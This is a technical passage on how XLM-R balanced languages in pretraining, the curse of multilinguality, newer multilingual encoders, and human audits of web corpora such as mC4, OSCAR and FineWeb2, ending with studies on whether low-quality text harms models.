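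### Balancing large and small languages

If Conneau and colleagues had drawn training text in proportion to the size of each corpus, XLM-R would have seen about 7,000 tokens of English for every token of Oromo. Equal amounts of every language would have gone to the other extreme. They chose a compromise, in which language i supplies the share

qᵢ = pᵢ^0.3 / Σ pⱼ^0.3

of the training text. Here pᵢ is the language's share of all sentences in the corpus, and the sum runs over all the languages. An exponent of 1 would leave the shares as they are, and an exponent of 0 would make them equal.

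CC-100 has 55,608 million tokens of English and 270 million of Basque, a ratio of 206 to 1. The denominator in the sampling formula is the same for both languages and cancels out, so if we use token counts in place of sentence counts, the ratio in training is 206^0.3, or about 5 to 1. The training ratio of English to Oromo is about 14 to 1. English makes up roughly 18% of the tokens in CC-100, but only 3 to 4% of the text sampled to train XLM-R.

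The team tried several exponents on a model for a hundred languages. Higher values improved results for English and French but lowered them for Swahili and Urdu. An exponent of 0.3 gave the best overall balance. They ran this test on Wikipedia text, so the best value for CC-100 could differ somewhat.

The drawback of the rule is that the model sees the same text from small corpora many times. For every pass through the English corpus, XLM-R went through the Basque corpus about 42 times and the Oromo corpus about 490 times. Marone, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *mmBERT*, put XLM-R's whole training run at 6 trillion tokens. That is, as a rough estimate, a few passes through the English text, around a hundred through the Basque and around a thousand through the Oromo.

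Repeating a corpus also repeats its errors. The model trains perhaps ten times on a mislabelled English page in the German corpus, where it is a tiny share of billions of tokens, but about a thousand times on the same page in the Oromo corpus, where it is a much larger share of the text. The sampling rule therefore gives the most weight per page to the corpora in which language identification is least reliable.

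### What Common Crawl added

The first results were far better than those of earlier multilingual models. The table shows XNLI accuracy after further training on English examples only.

| Model | Pretraining text | Parameters (millions) | English | Swahili | Urdu | Average, 15 languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual BERT | Wikipedia | 172 | 82.1 | 50.4 | 58.0 | 66.3 |
| XLM-100 | Wikipedia | 570 | 83.2 | 58.2 | 62.4 | 70.7 |
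| XLM-R Base | CC-100 | 270 | 85.8 | 66.5 | 68.3 | 76.2 |
| XLM-R | CC-100 | 550 | 89.1 | 73.9 | 73.8 | 80.9 |

XLM-R also did well in English, although training on many languages might be expected to weaken a model there. On GLUE, a set of English tests, it averaged 91.8, one point below RoBERTa, Facebook's English-only encoder.

Because the text was only one of several things that had changed, Conneau and colleagues measured its effect separately. For each language they tested, they trained two BERT models with the same architecture, one on Wikipedia and one on Common Crawl. XNLI accuracy was higher with Common Crawl, rising from 60.1 to 70.8 for Swahili and from 57.3 to 65.1 for Urdu, but by only 2.2 points for English. A single model trained on seven languages improved from 71.8 to 76.2. The team estimated that a BERT model needs at least a few hundred megabytes of text, which small Wikipedias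 cannot supply. Like CCNet's BERT tests, these comparisons do not separate the effect of filtering from that of quantity.

Longer training helped about as much. XLM had been trained only until it stopped getting better at predicting hidden tokens. Conneau and colleagues found that its results on other tasks kept improving after that point. With longer training and other changes to the procedure, they raised XLM's average from 71.3 to more than 75 without any Common Crawl text.

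Model size made a similar difference, with the large XLM-R scoring 4.7 points more than Base after training on the same corpus. But size cannot explain the large model's 10.2-point lead over XLM-100, which has slightly more parameters. Better training may account for four or five of those points, and the new text, larger vocabulary and other smaller changes for the rest, though gains measured on different models do not simply add up.

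### The curse of multilinguality

A model of fixed size has to divide its capacity among its languages. Adding languages helps up to a point, because a language with little training text benefits from what the model learns from related languages with more. In experiments by Conneau and colleagues, going from 7 to 15 languages brought gains, but adding more lowered accuracy in all languages. Average XNLI accuracy fell from 71.8% with 7 languages to 67.7% with 100. The team named this effect the "curse of multilinguality".

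The remedy is a larger model. Widening the layers from 768 to 960 numbers let a model for 30 languages match the one for seven. Widening them to 1,152 was not enough for a hundred languages, partly because the vocabulary stayed at 150,000 tokens, so each language had a smaller share of it.

Even so, one shared model can beat separate ones. On Common Crawl text, the single-language BERT models averaged 77.5 over seven languages, while the shared model averaged 76.2 with only English examples of the task. With examples machine-translated into all seven languages, the shared model reached 80.0. It was then trained on seven times as many task examples as each single-language model, and being able to use them is a practical advantage of a shared model.

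Blevins, Gonen and Zettlemoyer (2022), in *Analyzing the Mono- and Cross-Lingual Pretraining Dynamics of Multilingual Language Models*, looked for the same effect during training. They retrained XLM-R Base on CC-100 with smaller batches, saved 39 intermediate versions and tested what a simple classifier could extract from the last layer of each. The model learned most of the grammar of individual languages very early, but transfer between languages took much longer. After 20,000 of 1.5 million steps, the model was within 2% of its best result in every language at recognising which words in a sentence depend on each other.

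For some languages, results then got worse, even though the model kept improving at predicting hidden tokens in all of them. Blevins and colleagues suggest that this is another form of the curse, with languages competing for limited capacity. Large languages were also affected, and which ones declined depended on the task. Some of the knowledge had moved to lower layers, since these often did better than the last one. On XNLI, the best layer beat the last by an average of 2.9 points.

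### XLM-R's successors

XLM-R stayed in use for an unusually long time. Marone and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University wrote in September 2025 that it had "aged very well" and was still the best encoder for a very large number of languages. Their model, mmBERT, is one of several that now beat XLM-R Base. Some other recent encoders cover fewer languages than XLM-R's one hundred. *EuroBERT* (Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, 2025) covers 15 European and other widely spoken languages, *MrBERT* (Tamayo, Lacunza and colleagues, 2026) covers 35, and Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-Encoder-350M* (2026) covers 15.

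| Model | Languages | Training tokens | XNLI | XLM-R Base in the same test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroBERT, 210M | 15 | 5 trillion | 76.6 | 74.1 |
| mmBERT Base | 1,833 | 3 trillion | 77.1 | 74.6 |
| MrBERT | 35 | 6.1 trillion | 81.3 | 78.3 |
| LFM2.5-Encoder-350M | 15 | not stated | 79.8 | 78.2 |

XLM-R Base's score ranges from 74.1 to 78.3 because the teams tested different sets of languages and used different training settings. Scores are therefore comparable only within a row, where the newer models lead by 1.6 to 3 points. On XTREME, a wider set of multilingual tests, mmBERT scored 72.8 and XLM-R Base scored 70.4. The newer models also accept much longer texts. XLM-R can take 512 tokens at a time, while mmBERT can take 8,192.

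mmBERT reached its scores with half of XLM-R's training tokens, which Marone and colleagues attribute to better data. Most of its text comes from FineWeb2, with filtered English web text and smaller collections added. Its architecture is also newer, however, so the comparison does not show how much the data contributed.

mmBERT also changes how small languages enter training. It starts with 60 languages, goes up to 110, and adds the remaining 1,723 only for the last 100 billion tokens. Meanwhile, the exponent in the sampling rule falls from 0.7 to 0.5 and then to 0.3. This schedule is meant to avoid more than about five passes through a small corpus, where XLM-R made hundreds. Late exposure was enough for large gains in the two languages tested, including 15.4 points on question answering in Faroese.

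XLM-R still has the advantage in labelling individual words. It is better than mmBERT at finding names of people and places (61.4 against 58.2 on XTREME) and slightly better at tagging parts of speech. Tamayo and colleagues found the same pattern with MrBERT. EuroBERT also trails XLM-R at finding names. Its developers found that the gap mostly disappears when both models split the names into a similar number of tokens, so XLM-R's large vocabulary still helps here.

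Its broad coverage also helps. *ModernELECTRA* (2026) presents a compact encoder trained on 46 languages. The encoder is much worse than models trained on about a hundred languages at labeling words in languages it wasn't trained on, such as Tamil and Yoruba.

The larger versions of XLM-R remain more competitive with newer models than Base does. EuroBERT's 610-million-parameter model scored 81.9 on XNLI, practically the same as the large XLM-R at 81.7. Liquid AI compared 14 encoders on 17 tasks. A later XLM-R with 3.5 billion parameters came first, and the large XLM-R came third, just ahead of Liquid AI's own model. Twelve of the tasks were only in English, and the comparison did not include mmBERT.

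Encoders like XLM-R can still outperform newer generative models. *Rethinking what Matters* (2025) trained XLM-R and two generative models from 2024 on English examples and tested them in other languages. XLM-R tagged 62.0% of parts of speech correctly, compared with 38.8% for Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and 49.1% for Gemma 2 (9 billion). The generative models did slightly better on sentence pairs.

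A newer approach turns generative models into encoders. In *BidirLM*, Boizard, Deschamps-Berger and colleagues (2026) let Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3 use the words on both sides of a hidden token and trained them to predict it. Their 270-million-parameter model matched mmBERT Base on an extended version of the XTREME benchmark. Its multilingual training text came from FineWeb2-HQ, so it also relies on filtered Common Crawl pages.

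## What human readers found in the corpora, and whether it harms models

Developers of multilingual corpora have usually judged them by how well the resulting models perform, mostly in large languages. For *Quality at a Glance* (2021), Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues instead had 51 volunteers from language technology research read and label samples of the text. The samples, generally of 100 lines, came from 205 corpora, each covering one language or language pair. Less than half of the sample was usable in 87 of the corpora, including 15 in which none was usable.

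The corpora come from five collections: OSCAR and mC4, which are monolingual, and CCAligned, ParaCrawl and WikiMatrix, which are parallel. Google built mC4 from 71 Common Crawl snapshots to train its multilingual model mT5. The audit did not include CC-100. Kreutzer and colleagues took at least the ten smallest corpora in each collection and added languages for which they could find speakers, rather than choosing languages at random, so 87 out of 205 probably overstates the share of bad corpora.

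The volunteers labelled each line as correct, wrongly translated (in parallel corpora), in the wrong language, or not language at all. They were lenient and counted single words and boilerplate as correct, so the scores are upper limits. Where no speaker was available, volunteers used dictionaries and web searches. In a check on ten CCAligned corpora, people who did not know the language still agreed with proficient speakers 79% of the time on whether a sentence pair was correct.

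| Collection | Corpora read | Correct, macro-average | Correct, micro-average | Corpora under 50% correct | Corpora with nothing correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSCAR | 51 | 87.2% | 98.7% | 11 | 7 |
| mC4 | 48 | 72.4% | 92.7% | 9 | 0 |
| ParaCrawl | 21 | 76.1% | 83.0% | 4 | 0 |
| CCAligned | 65 | 29.3% | 53.5% | 44 | 7 |
| WikiMatrix | 20 | 23.7% | 50.6% | 19 | 1 |

The macro-average counts every language equally, while the micro-average weights each language by its amount of text. The gap between them helps explain why these faults went unnoticed. A random sentence from mC4 has a 63% chance of being in one of eight large European languages, which have few errors. Developers who check a random sample, or test their models only in those languages, will see few problems.

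The macro-average is also distorted, because it weights every corpus equally. OSCAR's Dimli corpus, a single correct sentence, counts as much as 3.8 billion sentences of English.

### Tiny failures in OSCAR, large ones in mC4

The eleven OSCAR corpora that scored under 50% had 336 sentences in total, far too few to train a model even if every sentence had been correct. The largest of them, Emilian-Romagnol, had 104 sentences. Among the audited OSCAR corpora with more than 200 sentences, Amharic scored lowest, at 81%.

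The failures in mC4 matter more because the corpora are big enough to use. Four of the nine are supposed to contain Bulgarian, Japanese, Russian or Chinese written in Latin letters, but most of their text is something else. The other five are in the table.

| mC4 corpus | Sentences | Correct | Wrong language | Not language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marathi | 7,774,331 | 40% | 50% | 10% |
| Luxembourgish | 2,740,336 | 17% | 8% | 75% |
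| Corsican | 494,913 | 33% | 48% | 19% |
| Shona | 326,392 | 37% | 58% | 5% |
| Hawaiian | 84,312 | 45% | 34% | 21% |

Marathi is one of the largest languages of India. If the sample is representative, some 4.7 million sentences in its corpus are useless.

A corpus with a lower percentage of correct sentences can still contain more of them. OSCAR's West Frisian was 97% correct but had only 67,762 sentences. mC4 had 1.1 million West Frisian sentences, of which 57%, or roughly 630,000, were correct. That is nearly ten times as many as in OSCAR, but mC4 also had almost half a million bad sentences, so the better choice for training depends on how much those harm the model.

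### Wrong languages and wrong codes

Much of the text labeled Shona in mC4, a language of Zimbabwe and Mozambique, was Kinyarwanda, a related language spoken in Rwanda. Google's classifier, CLD3, had no label for Kinyarwanda, so it labeled the text as a similar-looking language. Much of the Hawaiian corpus was Twi, an unrelated language of Ghana.

Sometimes the text is good but the language code is wrong. In the international standard, "als" means Tosk Albanian, but OSCAR's "als" corpus is in Alemannic. This is because fastText took the code from the Alemannic Wikipedia. The volunteers rated 93% of the corpus correct, yet anyone who trained an Albanian model on it would be using the wrong language. In JW300, a collection of texts from the Jehovah's Witnesses' website, 48 corpora have sign language codes but contain written text, mostly in English or Spanish. Videos with sign language interpreters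 on those pages probably caused the error.

Kreutzer and colleagues tested whether a better language classifier could clean up a finished corpus. They filtered the CCAligned corpora that were less than half correct, using a neural classifier like the one Caswell and colleagues had found effective. Median precision rose from 13.8% to 43.9%, so more than half of what the filter kept was still bad. The filter also lost 77.5% of recall, removing most of the good sentence pairs. For Lingala, precision rose from 8% to 80%, but the corpus shrank from about 22,000 pairs to 3,000.

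Kreutzer and colleagues warn that such corpora can lead to "representation washing". A collection that lists a hundred languages gives an impression of progress and fairness, even if it has hardly any usable text in some of them. Researchers may then put their effort elsewhere, or they may train a model on the bad text, get poor results and conclude that the language is too difficult. Kreutzer and colleagues therefore advise against releasing corpora with almost no text in the right language, and recommend reading a sample of 100 sentences before releasing or using any corpus.

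### Audits of newer corpora

Newer collections have similar problems. Signoroni and Rychlý (2026), in *Chi nas dal soch el sent de legn*, did a similar check for Lombard, which about 3.5 million people speak in northern Italy and southern Switzerland. One native speaker read 100 examples from each corpus. The NLLB collection lists 8.7 million pairs of Lombard and English sentences, but 99% of the sample was unusable. In the samples from three recent monolingual corpora, 45% of the text was usable for Glot500, 12% for HPLT 3.0 and 7% for CulturaX.

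These figures follow stricter rules than those of 2021, because Signoroni and Rychlý did not count boilerplate as usable. The rest of the CulturaX sample was boilerplate in Lombard, nearly all of it bot-written Wikipedia articles about towns and stations. Under the earlier rules, CulturaX would have scored 100% and HPLT only 13%, since most of the HPLT sample was not in Lombard. Some of it was in neighbouring languages such as Romansh, Ladin and Piedmontese.

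The 2021 labels also did not capture machine translation, since a translated page can be in the right language yet unlike anything a speaker would write. Katz, Goldman and colleagues (2026), in *MAMELOSHNLM*, checked all 143,708 pages of mC4's Yiddish corpus for it. They found that 42.2% came from known Yiddish sources, 29.8% were probably machine-translated, and 21.9% were in Hebrew, which uses the same script. The remaining 6.2% were short fragments, multilingual pages and small sources that the team had not catalogued.

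Katz and colleagues found the Hebrew with a classifier trained only to distinguish it from Yiddish. They looked for machine translation by searching for web addresses that marked a page as the Yiddish edition of a multilingual site. They then sampled 50 suspect sites and 50 native ones and counted the language editions of each. The suspect sites averaged 25 editions, while the native ones averaged fewer than one. Most of the suspect sites offered gambling, games or pornography, which are unlikely subjects for public websites aimed at today's mostly ultra-Orthodox Yiddish speakers. Words of Hebrew or Aramaic origin made up 10.2% of the content words on native pages but only 3.6% on the suspect ones.

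FineWeb2 is newer and more thoroughly cleaned than mC4, with filters fitted to each language. *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?* (Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan, 2026) audited its 26.5 million Slovak documents. An AI agent queried the corpus, read a limited number of documents and wrote rules to pick out suspicious groups of them. A native speaker then labelled samples without knowing which rule had selected them.

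The largest group was a machine-generated content farm of 1,408,437 documents on free web hosting. It makes up 5.3% of the Slovak documents and 12.3% of the words. It hardly existed before 2022, but accounts for 38.7% of the Slovak documents from one 2023 snapshot. The native speaker judged 14 of 19 documents sampled from the farm defective, compared with 2 of 25 sampled at random from the whole corpus.

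The farm passed FineWeb2's filters because its pages were confidently identified as Slovak and are not near-copies of each other. Even much stricter limits on language confidence and duplication would have let 87% of it through. The agent also found Czech or mixed Czech and Slovak text, but each of the two rules for detecting it matched less than 0.2% of the documents. For a language of this size, spam was a much bigger problem than wrong labels. Šuppa and colleagues did not test whether the farm affects models trained on the corpus.

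### Evidence that bad text harms models

Kreutzer and colleagues compared their ratings with the performance of M2M-124, a 124-language translation model trained on CCAligned, WikiMatrix and similar data. For 21 languages, they calculated the rank correlation between translation quality and each of three properties of the training text. Rank correlation is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated.

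| Property of the training text | Correlation, into English | Correlation, from English |
|---|---|---|
| Share of correct sentence pairs | 0.44 | 0.32 |
| Size of the corpus | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Share × size | 0.73 | 0.80 |

Multiplying a corpus's size by its share of good sentence pairs gives an estimate of how many good pairs it contains, and this estimate predicted translation quality best. The correlation with the share alone is weaker, and for translation from English it could easily be due to chance (p = 0.14). Larger corpora also tend to be cleaner, so 21 languages are too few to separate the effects of size and quality with confidence.

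Translation may also be more sensitive to bad data than encoder pretraining. In one WikiMatrix pair, the English sentence names Boris Johnson as prime minister of the UK, while the Dutch one names Mark Rutte as prime minister of the Netherlands. A translation model trained on such pairs learns to change the facts. An encoder could still learn from either sentence, since both are good sentences in their own language.

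### Evidence that it matters little

In *Does Corpus Quality Really Matter for Low-Resource Languages?* (2022), Artetxe, Aldabe and colleagues tested this for Basque. They built a corpus called EusCrawl from 33 hand-picked websites, mostly local news. Native speakers read 100 documents from each of EusCrawl, CC-100 and mC4 without knowing their source. They rated 66% of the EusCrawl documents high-quality, but less than a third of those from CC-100 or mC4.

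The team trained an encoder from scratch on each corpus, and another on the Basque Wikipedia, all for the same number of steps. They tested the models on five tasks, repeating each test five times.

| Training corpus | Tokens (millions) | Topic | Sentiment | Stance | Names | Questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EusCrawl | 423 | 76.2 | 77.7 | 57.4 | 86.8 | 34.6 | 66.5 |
| CC-100 | 416 | 76.2 | 78.8 | 63.4 | 85.2 | 35.8 | 67.9 |
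| mC4 | 1,004 | 75.3 | 80.4 | 59.1 | 86.0 | 35.2 | 67.2 |
| Wikipedia | 66 | 70.0 | 72.4 | 53.2 | 71.6 | 27.4 | 58.9 |

Doubling the share of high-quality documents thus did not improve performance. CC-100's lead over EusCrawl comes almost entirely from stance detection, the task of deciding whether a tweet is for or against something. Without that task, the averages for the three web corpora are within half a point of each other. EusCrawl contains little text resembling tweets, and Artetxe and colleagues suggest that a corpus's size and variety matter more than its quality. The Wikipedia result fits this explanation, since that corpus is small and narrow.

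However, the experiment cannot fully separate quality from subject matter. The faults in CC-100's Basque text were also fairly mild. The readers complained mainly of disjointed, messy or empty documents, not of text in other languages.

van Noord, Kuzman and colleagues (2024), in *Do Language Models Care About Text Quality?*, extended the comparison to more languages. They hired two professional linguists for each of eleven European languages to rate paragraphs from CC-100, OSCAR, mC4 and MaCoCu, a corpus collected directly from national web domains. This also supplies the reading of CC-100 that the 2021 audit lacked. Across the seven languages that all four corpora cover, 84.2% of MaCoCu's paragraphs were running text, as opposed to fragments, lists of words or text in another language. The figure was 84.1% for OSCAR, 79.4% for CC-100 and 63.7% for mC4. Only 0.4% of the CC-100 paragraphs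 were in the wrong language or not language at all.

To test the effect on models, the team trained XLM-R Base for another 50,000 steps on each corpus. They covered Albanian, Icelandic and Slovenian, with Croatian and Serbian grouped together. The table compares CC-100 with OSCAR in three of the languages. In the plausibility task, the model chooses which of two sentences is the more likely cause or effect of a third. In the commitment task, it judges whether a writer believes a statement.

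| Task | Serbian, CC-100 | Serbian, OSCAR | Albanian, CC-100 | Albanian, OSCAR | Icelandic, CC-100 | Icelandic, OSCAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 94.6 | 93.5 | 92.9 | 92.8 | 88.1 | 87.6 |
| Parts of speech | 92.6 | 92.4 | 94.1 | 94.0 | 93.6 | 93.5 |
| Plausibility | 61.2 | 58.0 | 60.8 | 55.7 | 59.1 | 59.4 |
| Commitment | 80.3 | 77.9 | 78.2 | 79.5 | 74.8 | 74.1 |

CC-100 is ahead in ten of the twelve comparisons, often by a tenth of a point. The largest gaps are in the plausibility task, where no model did well, given that guessing gives 50%. Van Noord and colleagues also ranked the models in every language and task, treating scores as tied unless they differed significantly. CC-100's average rank was 1.25, where 1 is best, and OSCAR's was 3.05, the worst of the four corpora.

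OSCAR was also the smallest corpus. For Slovenian, 50,000 training steps covered the OSCAR text 96 times but the CC-100 text only about nine times. The team therefore compared the models again after 10,000 steps, when repetition should matter less. CC-100 still led with an average rank of 1.40, while OSCAR improved to 2.70, about level with MaCoCu and mC4. This check reduces the effect of size but does not remove it, because 10,000 steps still covered the OSCAR text 5 to 19 times, depending on the language, and the CC-100 text at most six times.

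CC-100's first place is also weak evidence of its quality because XLM-R had already been trained on it. Van Noord and colleagues had thought this might put CC-100 at a disadvantage, since it offered the model nothing new, but they expected little effect because these languages make up a small part of the corpus. After seeing the results, they concluded that the overlap had more likely helped CC-100, though they could not say why. CC-100 even did better than all four corpora combined, which is hard to explain by the text alone.

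The results for the other corpora do not have this problem. mC4 had about 20 percentage points less running text than OSCAR or MaCoCu, yet after 10,000 steps, models trained on it performed about as well. This is better evidence that an encoder can tolerate a lot of messy text.

### Where the question remains open

Neither experiment tested the worst corpora. The Basque, Albanian and Slovenian corpora all have hundreds of megabytes of text or more, mostly in the right language. In van Noord and colleagues' audit, 164 of 200 Maltese paragraphs from mC4 were in the wrong language or not language at all, but they did not train on Maltese. A model can perhaps ignore some bad text when it also has plenty of good text, but that is no reason to expect the same when four-fifths of the corpus is bad or when it has only a few thousand good sentences.

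Removing bad text from a single source tests its effect more directly. *How Good is Your Wikipedia?* (Tatariya, Kulmizev and colleagues, 2024) did this with every Wikipedia except the English one, deleting text in the wrong script and duplicate or nearly duplicate articles. This removed 29% of the articles but only 12% of the characters. The Cebuano Wikipedia, mostly written by bots, lost 80% of its 6.1 million articles. Models trained on the remaining text largely matched or beat those trained on the full text, with the largest gains for the worst editions. Low-quality text therefore seems to harm models when there is enough of it, although this filter mainly removed repetition and would leave an English article in the French Wikipedia.

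Artetxe and colleagues and van Noord and colleagues both note that they tested only encoders, and that quality may matter more for models that generate text. Filtering with trained classifiers has improved such models in large languages. The Yiddish study offers a first indication for a small language. Katz and colleagues had Meta's Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) translate 5,287 English sentences into Yiddish. Words of Hebrew or Aramaic origin made up 1.6% of the content words in its translations, compared with 6.2% in the Yiddish originals. Llama often used a Germanic word instead, such as the equivalent of German "Familie" for "family". After further training on 5.3 billion tokens of carefully chosen Yiddish, mostly from digitised books, the share rose to 4.7%.

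A standard automatic score for translation quality barely differed with or without these words, so ordinary tests could miss this fault. The pattern resembles that of the machine-translated pages in mC4, but Katz and colleagues did not establish what Yiddish text Llama had learned from. They also did not train a second model on the same amount of Yiddish from mC4, so the improvement could come from the amount of Yiddish rather than its quality.
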